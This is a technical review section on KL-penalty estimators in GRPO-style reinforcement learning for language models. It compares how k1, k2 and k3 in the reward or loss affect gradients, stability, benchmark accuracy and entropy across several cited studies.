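Most of the objectives that Zhang and colleagues derive penalise distance from π_old, which they update periodically, rather than from a permanently frozen model. For the forward KL from π_old, the loss is w − log w − 1, which is k3's formula with w in place of r. Differentiating this loss gives the correct gradient without an extra weight, because the average is over samples from π_old, which doesn't depend on the parameters.

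Large values of w can destabilise training, so Zhang and colleagues subtract the KL term from the advantage and clip the w that multiplies the result. Clipping reduces the variance but makes the gradient slightly biased again. Their best version scored up to 6 percentage points higher on the AIME mathematics competitions than DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty. That version combines the corrected KL term with the new clipping rule and updates to the reference model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the correction alone helped.

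### The KL term in DeepSeek-V3.2

*DeepSeek-V3.2* uses the corrected term in a large training run. Its KL estimate is

w(r − log r − 1)

for each token, which is w·k3 with w inside the gradient. The report contrasts it with plain k3, particularly for tokens with a much lower probability under the policy than under the reference model. *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a commentary on the report, describes the problem with plain k3 as unbounded gradients.

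The danger is greatest with old samples. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.2 under the reference model and 0.1 under the policy that generated the batch, and later updates reduce it to 0.001. Plain k3 gives each sample of the token a weight of 1 − 200 = −199. The token makes up 10% of the old batch, so it contributes −19.9 to the average weight, compared with about −0.2 on-policy, where it would make up 0.1% of samples. With w·k3, each sample has a weight of −0.053, because w is 0.01 and r appears only inside a logarithm.

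The commentary also attributes the bias of k3 to cases where π is far below π_ref. The bias is most dangerous in those cases, but the gradient of plain k3 is wrong for the reverse KL whenever the two models differ.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* makes two other changes that affect off-policy training. It removes a response from the reward term if its advantage is negative and the policy has moved too far from the one that generated it, but the published objective still applies the KL penalty to that response. When top-p or top-k sampling restricts the allowed tokens, the training code stores the allowed set and applies it to the current policy. Otherwise, w would be a ratio of probabilities computed over two different sets of tokens.

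Truncation still makes the value of k3 too low, but the gradient of w·k3 remains correct for the restricted policy because that error doesn't depend on the parameters.

According to Raschka's *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*, DeepSeek's developers also tune the strength of the penalty for each domain and note that a very weak penalty, or none, often works best for mathematics.

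### The text before each token is old too

The weight w corrects for how often the old policy sampled a token, but the old policy also generated the text before that token. Correcting for both requires the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the whole response, which is the product of its token weights. If every token in a 1,000-token response had a weight of 1.01, the product would be about 21,000. If the logarithms of the weights instead varied independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the product would typically differ from 1 by a factor of about 5.

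*A Comedy of Estimators* gives this variance as the reason developers don't use the exact correction for long responses. It finds that none of the configurations it studies is unbiased off-policy for the divergence between whole responses, but accepts that w·k1 and w·k3 in the loss are unbiased for the token-level divergence. The "unbiased" estimate in *DeepSeek-V3.2* is unbiased in the same limited sense. It gives the correct reverse-KL gradient for the next token, averaged over text from an older policy, but leaves out each token's effect on the divergence of later tokens.

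## What happened when the estimators were compared in training?

The algebra implies that k1 in the loss has no effect on average and that k3 gives a gradient that is badly wrong in the reward and less wrong in the loss. Tang and Munos, Liu and colleagues, and *A Comedy of Estimators* tested this by training language models that differed only in their KL term. All three used mathematics problems with checkable answers, but β ranged from 0.001 to 1. Only Liu and colleagues and *A Comedy of Estimators* recorded entropy, and their results conflict on whether k3 in the loss preserves more of it than a correct gradient does.

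### k1 in the loss

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 7,300 problems, with β = 0.5 and no entropy bonus. Each update used eight fresh responses to each of 32 prompts. With k1 in the loss, the training curves, including entropy, were nearly identical to those of a run without a penalty. Late in training, however, the 7B policy suddenly moved further from the reference model than it had without a penalty, while its reward stayed about the same. Liu and colleagues attribute the jump to gradient noise.

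In *A Comedy of Estimators*, the noise did more damage. Its main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition questions, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Llama became unstable at every β except 0.1. For Qwen, the text and a figure caption both list β = 1 as unstable, but the text gives 0.3 as the other unstable value and the caption gives 0.1. According to the text, the stable Qwen runs, at 0.05 and 0.1, performed much like training without a penalty.

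Using k1 in the loss can do damage when β is large, even though the term's average gradient is zero, because it subtracts β from every advantage. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly half the time. After GRPO's normalisation, correct answers have an advantage of 1 and wrong answers −1. With β = 1 these become 0 and −2, so every nonzero term in the update pushes down the probability of a sampled token. The effect of the shift would cancel over infinitely many samples, but in a finite batch it adds noise in proportion to β. With β = 0.05 the advantages are 0.95 and −1.05, and the extra noise is slight. This doesn't explain why Llama failed at 0.05 but not at 0.1, or why Liu and colleagues' runs didn't fail at 0.5. With so few runs, the pattern of failures may be due to chance.

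In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Qwen's training with k1 in the loss collapsed at every β with four updates per batch of samples. This fits the earlier result that k1 in the loss pushes the current policy without limit away from the older policy that produced the samples. Training with k1 in the reward stayed stable with four updates per batch.

### k3 in the reward

With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β from 0.05 to 1, for both Qwen and Llama. This fits the derivation, in which the penalty can push the policy away from the reference model without limit. *A Comedy of Estimators* suggests that the gradient's high variance may have contributed to the collapse, along with its bias.

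Another run in the same paper points to the bias. It put k3 in both the reward and the loss, with β = 0.1, and Qwen trained successfully for 150 steps. Let g_t be the gradient of the log-probability of token t. Adding the two KL terms gives

Σ_t g_t · (−log r_t + Σ_{s≠t} k3_s)

Adding k3 to the loss cancels the biased part of each token's own weight but leaves the k3 values of the other tokens, which supply most of the noise in a response of several hundred tokens. If noise alone had caused the collapse, this change should have helped little. The test is not conclusive, because this run was shorter than the 300 steps plotted for k3 in the reward.

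A policy that keeps dropping tokens the reference model uses should also lose entropy. Neither of the two studies that recorded entropy reports it for k3 in the reward, so this prediction is untested. None of the three studies trained a language model with k2 in the reward.

### k3 in the loss against the correct gradient

Training with k3 in the loss is stable, which makes its differences from the correct gradient harder to detect. In Tang and Munos's 100-option simulations, the correct gradient brought the policy closer to the reverse-KL optimum as the number of samples per update increased, up to 64. With k3 in the loss, which leads to the forward-KL optimum instead, the policy's distance from the reverse-KL optimum levelled off at a higher value.

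The difference nearly disappeared when Tang and Munos trained an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the MATH problems. They plotted each run's reward against its measured divergence from the reference model. k3 in the loss and the correct gradient produced similar curves at β = 0.001 and at other values of β, while k1 in the loss produced the least reward for a given divergence. Tang and Munos suggest that the policy had stayed close enough to the reference model for the forward and reverse KL to be almost equal, and that longer training might separate the two penalties.

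A distillation experiment, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, tested the estimators on a larger divergence. The reference model was a 70B Llama, the policy was an 8B Llama, and the only objective was to reduce the KL between them. The correct per-token gradient reduced the reverse KL steadily, but using k3 in the loss reduced it only a little. The gradient for whole responses worked better than either, and cumulative and leave-one-out noise reduction both improved it further.

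Noise is a likely reason that k3 failed in distillation, even though its per-token gradient is a forward-KL gradient and the forward KL is also zero when the two models agree. Much of the useful signal comes from tokens that the larger model favours and the smaller one rarely generates, and with four responses per gradient estimate, most updates contain few of them. *A Comedy of Estimators* attributes the stability of k3 in the loss to its resemblance to distillation from the starting model. That resemblance is more helpful in reinforcement learning, where the policy starts as a copy of its teacher and r therefore starts at 1 for every token.

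### Accuracy at equal β

The largest reported differences come from the main experiments in *A Comedy of Estimators*, which compared k1 in the reward with k3 in the loss after 250 training steps. The tests were MATH500 and MATH2, which cover mathematics, and college physics, chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Scores are percentage accuracy, averaged over 32 sampled answers per question.

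| Model and test | Before training | k1 in reward, β = 0.05 | k3 in loss, β = 0.05 | k1 in reward, β = 0.1 | k3 in loss, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 26.3 | 64.0 | 61.3 | 61.4 | 58.8 |
| Qwen, MATH2 | 12.9 | 36.4 | 33.7 | 34.6 | 32.0 |
| Qwen, physics | 13.3 | 50.8 | 42.9 | 41.9 | 35.0 |
| Qwen, chemistry | 10.3 | 43.1 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 28.6 |
| Qwen, biology | 17.3 | 64.7 | 52.5 | 51.7 | 42.5 |
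| Llama, MATH500 | 32.6 | 48.1 | 41.9 | 46.2 | 43.4 |
| Llama, MATH2 | 9.7 | 22.6 | 19.3 | 19.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama, physics | 43.2 | 67.1 | 61.5 | 61.7 | 59.8 |
| Llama, chemistry | 30.6 | 51.6 | 51.2 | 47.6 | 45.9 |
| Llama, biology | 59.2 | 79.6 | 78.7 | 76.8 | 76.0 |

At equal β, k1 in the reward scored higher on every test. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6.21% on the mathematics tests and 19.06% on the science tests, which the paper treats as out-of-domain. Llama's advantage was larger on mathematics (15.94%) than on science (3.65%). These are relative gains, not percentage points, so Qwen's 64.0 against 61.3 on MATH500 counts as 4.4%.

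The 19.06% is weak evidence that the correct gradient protects knowledge outside mathematics. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Before training, Qwen scored only 10% to 17% in the chat format used for training, but 25% to 40% without it. The grading software probably couldn't read many of its answers in the chat format. If so, part of the later improvement came from learning to present an answer. Llama had already been trained to follow instructions and started above 25% on all three science tests. Its advantage on chemistry was 0.4 points, less than half a question on a test of 113.

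### The same estimate in the reward and the loss

*A Comedy of Estimators* compared three penalties that should all have the correct average gradient, including k3 in both the reward and the loss. It trained Qwen with each of them, and with k3 in the loss alone, for 150 steps at β = 0.1.

| Test | k1 in reward | k1 in both | k3 in both | k3 in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 61 | 60 | 60 | 59 |
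| MATH2 | 37 | 34 | 34 | 32 |
| Physics | 44 | 41 | 45 | 37 |
| Chemistry | 37 | 36 | 41 | 28 |
| Biology | 52 | 55 | 59 | 44 |

k3 in the loss had the lowest score on every test, which makes it unlikely that its disadvantage was due to chance alone. But the three correct penalties differed from one another by up to 7 points, on biology. Their average gradients should be the same, so noise and details of implementation can evidently produce differences of that size on the science tests. The gap between k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss on biology was 8 points.

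### Training on older samples

Large training systems often let one group of machines generate responses while another updates the policy. *A Comedy of Estimators* tested this asynchronous training with samples up to ten updates old and β = 0.005. It trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Both runs used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards.

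None of the four combinations of k1 and k3 has an unbiased gradient for whole responses when the samples come from an earlier version of the policy, but the ranking stayed the same. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss. It was unstable with k1 in the loss, with k3 in the reward and with no penalty, so the two penalties that worked also stabilized training, in addition to restraining the policy. On the same five tests as before, Qwen scored 2 to 6 points higher with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, for example 66.4 versus 63.7 on MATH500.

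### k2 against k3 in the loss

Comparing k1 in the reward with k3 in the loss changes both the formula and where it is applied. Liu and colleagues kept the penalty in the loss and changed only the formula, using the same Qwen2.5-Math models and β = 0.5. The table gives their average benchmark scores. The general tests are ARC-Challenge, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, all multiple-choice.

| Penalty | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general |
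|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| None | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k3 in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

k2, whose per-token gradient is correct, kept the policy closer to the reference model and gave steadier rewards. It also scored slightly lower than k3 on every average. Liu and colleagues say that the tighter constraint of k2 substantially degraded performance, which is true relative to no penalty, but k3 lost nearly as much.

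The penalty was so strong that neither policy could move far from the reference. In the 7B model's plots, the axis for the log-probability difference between policy and reference ends at about 0.001 with k2 or k3, and at 0.08 with k1 or no penalty. Before training, the 7B model scored only 18% on ARC-Challenge, where guessing would give about 25%, so the general scores probably suffer from the same formatting problem as Qwen's science scores. A policy held this close to the reference had little chance to learn a new answer format.

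The paper's header lists it as published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, but this isn't evidence of acceptance, because the same header appears on the version of 2 October 2025, before the conference had announced its decisions. Zhang and colleagues' paper on KL-regularised policy gradients does have a page in the ICLR 2026 proceedings.

### The measured difference in entropy

*A Comedy of Estimators* measured the entropy of Qwen2.5-7B at several checkpoints during training on MATH, using the MATH test problems and the MMLU biology questions. On both, entropy was lower with k1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, than with k3 in the loss, which GRPO uses and which gives a biased one. The forward KL between the reference model and the policy, measured over whole responses, was lower with k3 in the loss, so by this measure the policy stayed closer to the reference model.

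Liu and colleagues found the opposite ranking on the 1.5B model, where entropy was slightly higher with k2 in the loss than with k3. For a single token, k2 in the loss has the same gradient as k1 in the reward, so each study compared k3 with a different version of the correct penalty, and they disagreed about which gave higher entropy.

The results may disagree because the policies moved different distances from the reference model. In the earlier two-token example, the correct penalty resisted sharpening more strongly while the policy was fairly close to the reference model, but k3 in the loss resisted more strongly on average once the policy was very concentrated. Liu and colleagues used a strong penalty that kept the policy close to the reference model, so k2 should preserve slightly more entropy in their setting. *A Comedy of Estimators* used weaker penalties that allowed the policy to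 move further, so k3 should preserve more. At the same β, the forward-KL optimum also has higher entropy on average than the reverse-KL optimum when the reference model already answers a fair share of questions correctly, as Qwen does on MATH.

That explanation has a weakness. If the small log-probability differences in the 7B runs were spread evenly over tokens, r would lie within about 5% of 1, where the k2 and k3 gradients differ by less than 3%. A difference that small should hardly affect entropy. Either a few tokens with large ratios caused the difference at 1.5B, or it was noise.

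Where the penalty is placed may also be a cause, because only a penalty in the reward accounts for each token's effect on later tokens, and that part of the gradient can raise or lower entropy. Neither study compared k2 in a per-token loss with k1 in the reward, which would have isolated the effect of placement.

*A Comedy of Estimators* says that neither the entropy nor the forward-KL result directly explains why k1 in the reward scored higher. Lower entropy could still explain part of it, because the paper sampled its test answers at temperature 1, from the policy's full distribution. Suppose a policy gives the right answer with probability 60% and four wrong answers with 10% each. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them raises accuracy to 90% and lowers entropy from 1.23 to 0.46 nats, although the policy still ranks the answers in the same order. If training sharpened the policy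 in this way, k1 in the reward would lose much of its advantage in a test that used only each model's most probable answer.

### Equal β is not equal strength

Most of these comparisons used the same β for both penalties, but a penalty in the reward sums the estimates over the whole response, and a per-token loss does not. With β = 0.05, k3 in the loss can lower a sampled token's effective advantage by at most 0.05. With k1 in the reward, a response whose total log-ratio is 20 nats above the group's average loses 1 point, as much as it gains from a correct answer.

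By this calculation, k1 in the reward should be the stronger penalty, but the measurements suggest that it was the weaker one, since it let the policy's forward KL grow larger and its entropy fall further. This order is possible, because in the earlier three-token example the gradient from k3 in the loss was about twice as strong as the correct gradient. That ratio depends on the probabilities chosen, so the formulas alone don't determine which penalty is stronger in a given run.

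Policies generally scored worse as the penalty grew stronger. *A Comedy of Estimators* found that accuracy on MATH rose as β fell, both for k1 in the reward and for k3 in the loss. In Liu and colleagues' on-policy runs, training without a penalty beat k2 and k3 on all four averages. A comparison at equal β therefore favours whichever penalty restrains the policy less. In both studies, the policy that moved further also scored higher. It was trained with k1 in the reward in *A Comedy of Estimators* and with k3 in the loss in Liu and colleagues' study.

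The first table allows a rough correction. Averaged over the five tests, k1 in the reward at β = 0.1 scores 45.0 on Qwen and 50.4 on Llama, while k3 in the loss at β = 0.05 scores 45.5 and 50.5. With β = 0.05 for both, k1 led by 6.3 points on Qwen and 3.3 on Llama, so doubling its β removes its average advantage on both models. Llama still scores 4.3 points higher on MATH500 with k1 and 3.6 points lower on chemistry. These gaps might reflect the different gradients, but they are no larger than the differences among the three correct penalties on the science tests.

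Tang and Munos avoided the problem by comparing rewards at the same realised KL. They used almost the same model and the same training problems as the Llama runs in *A Comedy of Estimators*, and found little difference between k3 in the loss and the correct gradient. Their comparison covered only training reward and a much smaller β, so it doesn't rule out a difference on other tests. But it suggests that a developer who tunes β separately for each penalty would see gaps much smaller than 19%.

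*What Broke & Why* (2026), a review of practical problems in reinforcement learning, cites the large out-of-domain improvement as a reason to put k1 in the reward. It also claims that with k3 in the loss the KL "barely regularizes despite a reasonable β". The experiments don't support that as a general description. Putting k3 in the loss kept the forward KL lower than putting k1 in the reward, stabilised asynchronous training at β = 0.005, and at β = 0.5 lowered the 7B model's mathematics score by 10 points compared with no penalty. It had little effect only in distillation, where the two models started far apart.

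Matching runs on realised KL would not control for their entropy, so a comparison of KL estimators has to measure both. *ReCo* (2026), which reweights GRPO's updates, reports a final entropy of 0.164 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, about four times the 0.041 for ordinary GRPO, with KL from the reference model on a similar scale.

The formulas may rank differently when software uses only the value of the estimate. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) used KL estimates to decide which updates to clip while training Qwen3-1.7B. It tested k1, k2, an importance-weighted k3 and the full sum over the vocabulary, and found k3 best for this purpose. A clipping rule compares the estimate with a threshold, so the accuracy of the value matters directly, and the result gives little evidence about which formula makes a good penalty.

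The largest policy in any of the penalty comparisons had 8 billion parameters. The longest runs in *A Comedy of Estimators* lasted 350 steps, and Liu and colleagues' 7B runs lasted about 200. The forward and reverse KL are likely to differ least in short runs that start from the reference model. Except in distillation, these experiments therefore provide little evidence about how the penalties behave once a policy has moved far from the reference.

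## How much of a model's entropy does the KL term control in practice?

In a per-token loss, the KL penalty changes a token's effective advantage by β times the weight on that token. If the policy makes a token ten times as probable as the reference model does, the correct weight is log 10, or 2.30. The penalty then lowers the token's advantage by 0.0023 at β = 0.001 and by 0.23 at β = 0.1, compared with GRPO's normalised advantages, which are usually around 1 in size. The table gives β times the weight for several cases. Positive values lower the token's probability.

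| Policy's probability relative to the reference | Penalty | β = 0.001 | β = 0.04 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times higher | correct | 0.0023 | 0.092 | 0.23 |
| 10 times higher | k3 in the loss | 0.0009 | 0.036 | 0.09 |
| 10 times lower | correct | −0.0023 | −0.092 | −0.23 |
| 10 times lower | k3 in the loss | −0.009 | −0.36 | −0.9 |
| 1,000 times lower | correct | −0.0069 | −0.28 | −0.69 |
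| 1,000 times lower | k3 in the loss | −1.0 | −40 | −100 |

A KL penalty in the reward is summed over the response's tokens, so it can be larger. The earlier response whose log-ratio was 20 nats above its group's average would lose 0.02 points of reward at β = 0.001 and 2 points at β = 0.1.

The choice of estimator matters only if the penalty is strong enough to compete with the reward and the policy is far enough from the reference model for the formulas to give different results. These conditions tend to conflict, because a large β holds the policy close to the reference model, where k2 and k3 have nearly the same gradient in the loss, while a small β lets the policy move away but leaves both penalties weak. Both conditions are most likely to hold in long runs at a moderate β, or when the policy starts far from its reference model, as in distillation. The last row of the table shows an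 exception, in which k3 in the loss can match the reward even at β = 0.001 if the policy samples a token that is a thousand times less likely under the policy than under the reference model.

### Why maximising reward lowers entropy

The change in entropy during training is minus a covariance:

dH/dt = −Cov(log π, d log π/dt)

*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) proves that entropy falls when training raises the log-probability of tokens that are already probable, and rises when it favours improbable ones. Differentiating the entropy, −Σ π log π, gives −Σ (dπ/dt)(1 + log π). The 1 drops out because probabilities always sum to one, and dπ/dt equals π times d log π/dt, so the derivative is −Σ π (d log π/dt) log π.

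To connect this to the reward, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, treat the logits as free parameters. One policy-gradient step of size η then changes entropy by approximately

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, π·A)

where A is the advantage. The earlier formula for a penalty's effect on entropy is the same covariance, with the penalty's weight in place of −A. In the three-token example, rewarding only the first token lowers entropy, as before, but rewarding only the third, which has a probability of 0.02, raises it by 0.005 per unit step.

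Reward usually lowers entropy because a pretrained model already tends to give correct answers higher probability. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on-policy, the covariance stayed positive and followed a curve similar to the fall in entropy. It was larger on easy questions, where the model's most likely answers are more often correct.

They also trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with β = 0. Entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero. On average, 73% of the loss in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. They fitted the relation between validation performance R and entropy with

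R = −a·exp(H) + b

where a and b depend on the model and the data. On this curve, performance can't exceed b − a, which it reaches when entropy is zero.

The curve describes runs without entropy control and isn't a general limit. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an adaptive entropy bonus that kept entropy near its starting value. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition still rose, and reached a higher level than in a run whose entropy collapsed.

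### A small average force

Most of the reward's effects on entropy cancel out, so comparing 0.0023 with an advantage of 1 can understate the relative effect of the KL penalty at β = 0.001. Cui and colleagues measured each token's contribution to the covariance at the first training step, using a version of the formula without the factor π. The average was 0.003, although the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. The top 0.2% averaged 3.11, which adds 0.0062 to the overall mean, so the contributions of the remaining tokens must have had a negative sum.

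In the same version of the formula, the correct KL penalty adds β Cov(log π, log(π/π_ref)) to the change in entropy. This covariance is 0.53 in the three-token example. The penalty would then offset about a sixth of the average of 0.003 at β = 0.001, and would be about seven times as large as that average at β = 0.04. This comparison is rough, since it combines an invented policy with a measurement from one model at one step. But it shows how a penalty hundreds of times smaller than a typical advantage could still affect entropy, because the penalty pushes consistently in one direction while the advantages largely cancel.

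The most extreme covariances probably come from rare tokens in wrong answers. A token's log-probability can exceed the batch average by no more than the entropy, and in a group of eight responses with rewards of 0 or 1, the largest normalised advantage is about 2.6. A probable token in a correct answer can therefore reach a covariance of 5.65 only if the average entropy is above 2 nats. Jin and colleagues conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. Both findings can hold, because the ordinary policy gradient includes the factor π, which gives rare tokens much less weight in the total.

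### What a reference-KL penalty did to entropy

When Cui and colleagues added β KL(π || π_ref) to the loss, entropy became stable but validation accuracy fell. They don't name the estimator they used. It probably wasn't k1, since k1 in the loss has no average effect on-policy, but it could have been k2 or k3. The experiment therefore shows that a reference penalty can control entropy, but not which estimator does so best.

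"The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models" reports more success with KL-Cov than with a KL penalty toward the original model. KL-Cov penalises only the tokens with the highest covariance between log-probability and advantage, which are 0.2% of tokens for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02% for the 32B model. It penalises change from the policy that generated the batch, so it slows the loss of entropy without pulling the policy back to the original model. The paper's formula contains KL(π_old || π), but its pseudocode uses the absolute log-ratio |log π − log π_old|, whose gradient is the same size for small and large changes. With β = 1, the penalty therefore pushes each selected token about as hard as an advantage of 1 would.

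When entropy levelled off in the ordinary GRPO run, it was more than ten times higher in the KL-Cov run. KL-Cov also raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 38.6 to 40.6 for the 7B model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for the 32B model. Clip-Cov, which removes some high-covariance tokens from the update instead of penalising them, scored 40.4 and 50.3.

Higher entropy does not reliably produce better accuracy. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), Clip-Cov finished with one of the lowest entropies and one of the highest accuracies, while KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training but did not achieve the best accuracy. Jin and colleagues found that the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy during training varied by test. It was 0.42 on AIME 2024, 0.09 on MATH500 and −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

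### Clipping

PPO and GRPO stop the reward from changing a token's probability further once the importance weight w = π/π_old leaves a set range, usually 0.8 to 1.2. The upper limit applies to tokens with positive advantages and the lower limit to tokens with negative ones. *DAPO* (2025), which presents a training recipe from ByteDance and its collaborators, points out that the upper limit mostly restrains rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise freely because its limit of 1.08 is above the maximum probability of 1.

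DAPO raises the upper clipping limit to 1.28 and drops the KL term. In its plots for Qwen2.5-32B, the higher limit prevented the entropy collapse seen with the lower one. The full recipe scored 50 on AIME 2024, compared with 30 for ordinary GRPO, but it also changed how the loss averages over tokens, how it treats overlong responses and which prompts it uses. Raising the clipping limit accounted for 2 of the 20 points. The published comparison doesn't isolate the removal of the KL term, so DAPO shows that a run can do well without the penalty, but not what removing it contributed.

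Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy* that clipping can affect entropy whatever the reward is. Clipping at the lower limit raises entropy, and clipping at the upper limit lowers it. Jin and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Entropy rose during training with an upper limit of 1.28, and collapsed fastest when they loosened the lower limit from 0.8 to 0.72, which let training suppress rare tokens further. Tightening the lower limit to 0.88 preserved more entropy than the default. Taking more updates per batch sped up whichever change in entropy was already under way.

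The effect of clipping on the KL penalty depends on whether the penalty is in the loss or the reward. GRPO's loss adds the KL term outside the clipped expression, so the term still acts on tokens for which clipping has removed the reward gradient. Suppose updates have raised a rare token's probability by 25% and its advantage is 1. If the upper limit on the probability ratio is 1.2, only the KL term acts directly on the token, and even a weight of 0.0023 can push its probability back down. If the limit is 1.28, the reward still pushes the probability up, about 500 times as strongly as the KL term pushes it down. When the KL estimate is part of the reward instead, clipping removes its gradient along with the rest of the reward gradient.

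Filtering prompts has a similar effect. When every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero, and only a KL term in the loss still produces a gradient. DAPO discards such groups, which become more common as accuracy improves. Adding this filter to a run with a KL penalty would therefore weaken the penalty's influence without changing β, especially late in training.

The on-policy comparisons of estimators by Liu and colleagues and in *A Comedy of Estimators* avoid the clipping problem, since w is always 1 at the first update, but comparisons between complete training recipes usually have this problem. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* reports that even numerical precision can significantly change how entropy develops.

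### Entropy bonuses

An explicit entropy bonus of strength α changes what the KL penalty pulls towards. Adding it to the decomposition of the reverse KL gives

αH(π) − β KL(π || π_ref) = (α + β)H(π) + β E_π[log π_ref]

For a single token, the optimal policy is then proportional to

π_ref^(β/(α+β)) · exp(R/(α+β))

The exponent on π_ref flattens the reference model's distribution in the same way as sampling at temperature (α + β)/β. With α = 0.005 and β = 0.001, the entropy bonus and KL penalty together are equivalent to a KL penalty of strength 0.006 towards the reference model at temperature 6, where most language models produce nonsense. An entropy bonus that looks small can therefore outweigh the part of the KL penalty that favours plausible text.

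Without a KL term, the entropy bonus pulls the policy towards a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, which helps to explain why its coefficient is hard to set. Cui and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect and 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 held entropy steady but did not improve accuracy over the other baselines. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports that, with a constant coefficient, test scores were similar, but entropy exploded midway through training and responses became long and repetitive. An adaptive coefficient prevented this.

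Jin and colleagues used an adaptive entropy bonus whose coefficient rises while entropy is below a target and falls while entropy is above it. This makes entropy curves a poor way to compare KL estimators. If one estimator lets entropy fall faster, the coefficient rises to compensate, and the two estimators' curves can look alike. The difference would show up in the coefficient.

### Reference resets

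Some training runs periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. Each reset reduces the KL to zero and makes r equal to 1 for every token, so k2 and k3 in the loss again have nearly identical gradients. The penalty then pulls towards the entropy of the new reference, so it no longer helps to restore entropy that the policy lost before the reset.

Suppose the reference policy is reset to the current policy after each round of training, and each round reaches its optimum. With the correct reverse-KL gradient, i rounds at strength β then produce the same policy as one round at strength β/i. In the three-token example with β = 1, entropy is 0.763 nats after one round and 0.045 after five. With k3 in the loss, which leads to the forward-KL optimum, it is 0.802 after one round and 0.118 after five. Resets therefore lower entropy in both cases, but more slowly under the forward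 KL.

Real runs don't reach the optimum between resets, and the path they take can affect the result. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with keeping the reference model fixed and using β/i in round i. Resets did best, followed by the β/i schedule and then a constant β. The paper attributes the advantage of resets to their keeping the policy near a region where the reward model was reliable, which a falling β does not ensure. The experiment was about reward hacking with learned reward models, so it doesn't establish that resets preserve diversity. *A Comedy of Estimators* notes that regular resets can also close the performance gap between asynchronous training with and without a KL penalty.

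### Is the penalty necessary with verifiable rewards?

Lambert's argument for removing the penalty is that a program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. DAPO's is that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point to improve. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, lists Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo among the projects that dropped the KL loss and still performed well. It also cites an ablation in Open-Reasoner-Zero in which the penalty restricted the growth of response length. But Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept the KL loss and also reported substantial improvements.

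Direct comparisons on mathematics show little benefit from the KL penalty. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), Qwen3-1.7B averaged 53.4% on five tests after GRPO with the penalty and 54.0% without it. Removing the penalty lowered the average for the paper's own method, so neither result is strong evidence that the penalty helps or hurts accuracy.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found a clearer drawback to the KL penalty. The developers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with k3 in the loss at β = 0.001. In the second stage of training, the penalty pulled the policy back until its KL from the reference model was close to zero, and accuracy on AIME 2024 stopped improving much. The comparison with a single advantage would rule out such an effect, but the comparison of average forces allows it. The developers set β to zero for the released models. The second stage also used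 a target entropy of 0.2, so the experiment doesn't show what the KL penalty alone would have done to entropy. Zhang and colleagues likewise found better performance at β = 0.0001 than at 0.001, using a forward-KL penalty towards a periodically updated reference.

The main argument for keeping the penalty is stability. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training collapsed easily without it, and that β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. The paper suggests that the nature of visual-spatial problems may be responsible. At that β, the correct penalty changes a token's advantage by only 0.00023 when the token's probability has changed tenfold. If the penalty was k3 in the loss, as in GRPO, it could still have had a strong effect on tokens that had become thousands of times less likely. The asynchronous runs in *A Comedy of Estimators* also became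 unstable without a penalty.

There is less evidence that the penalty preserves diversity. In *ReToolSQL*, entropy fell more slowly with the penalty, and accuracy improved for longer. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, the penalty held entropy steady, but accuracy fell. Jin and colleagues found that entropy during training correlated strongly with the diversity of a model's responses, so a penalty that preserves entropy probably preserves some diversity too. Most of these comparisons report average accuracy, which wouldn't reveal that benefit.

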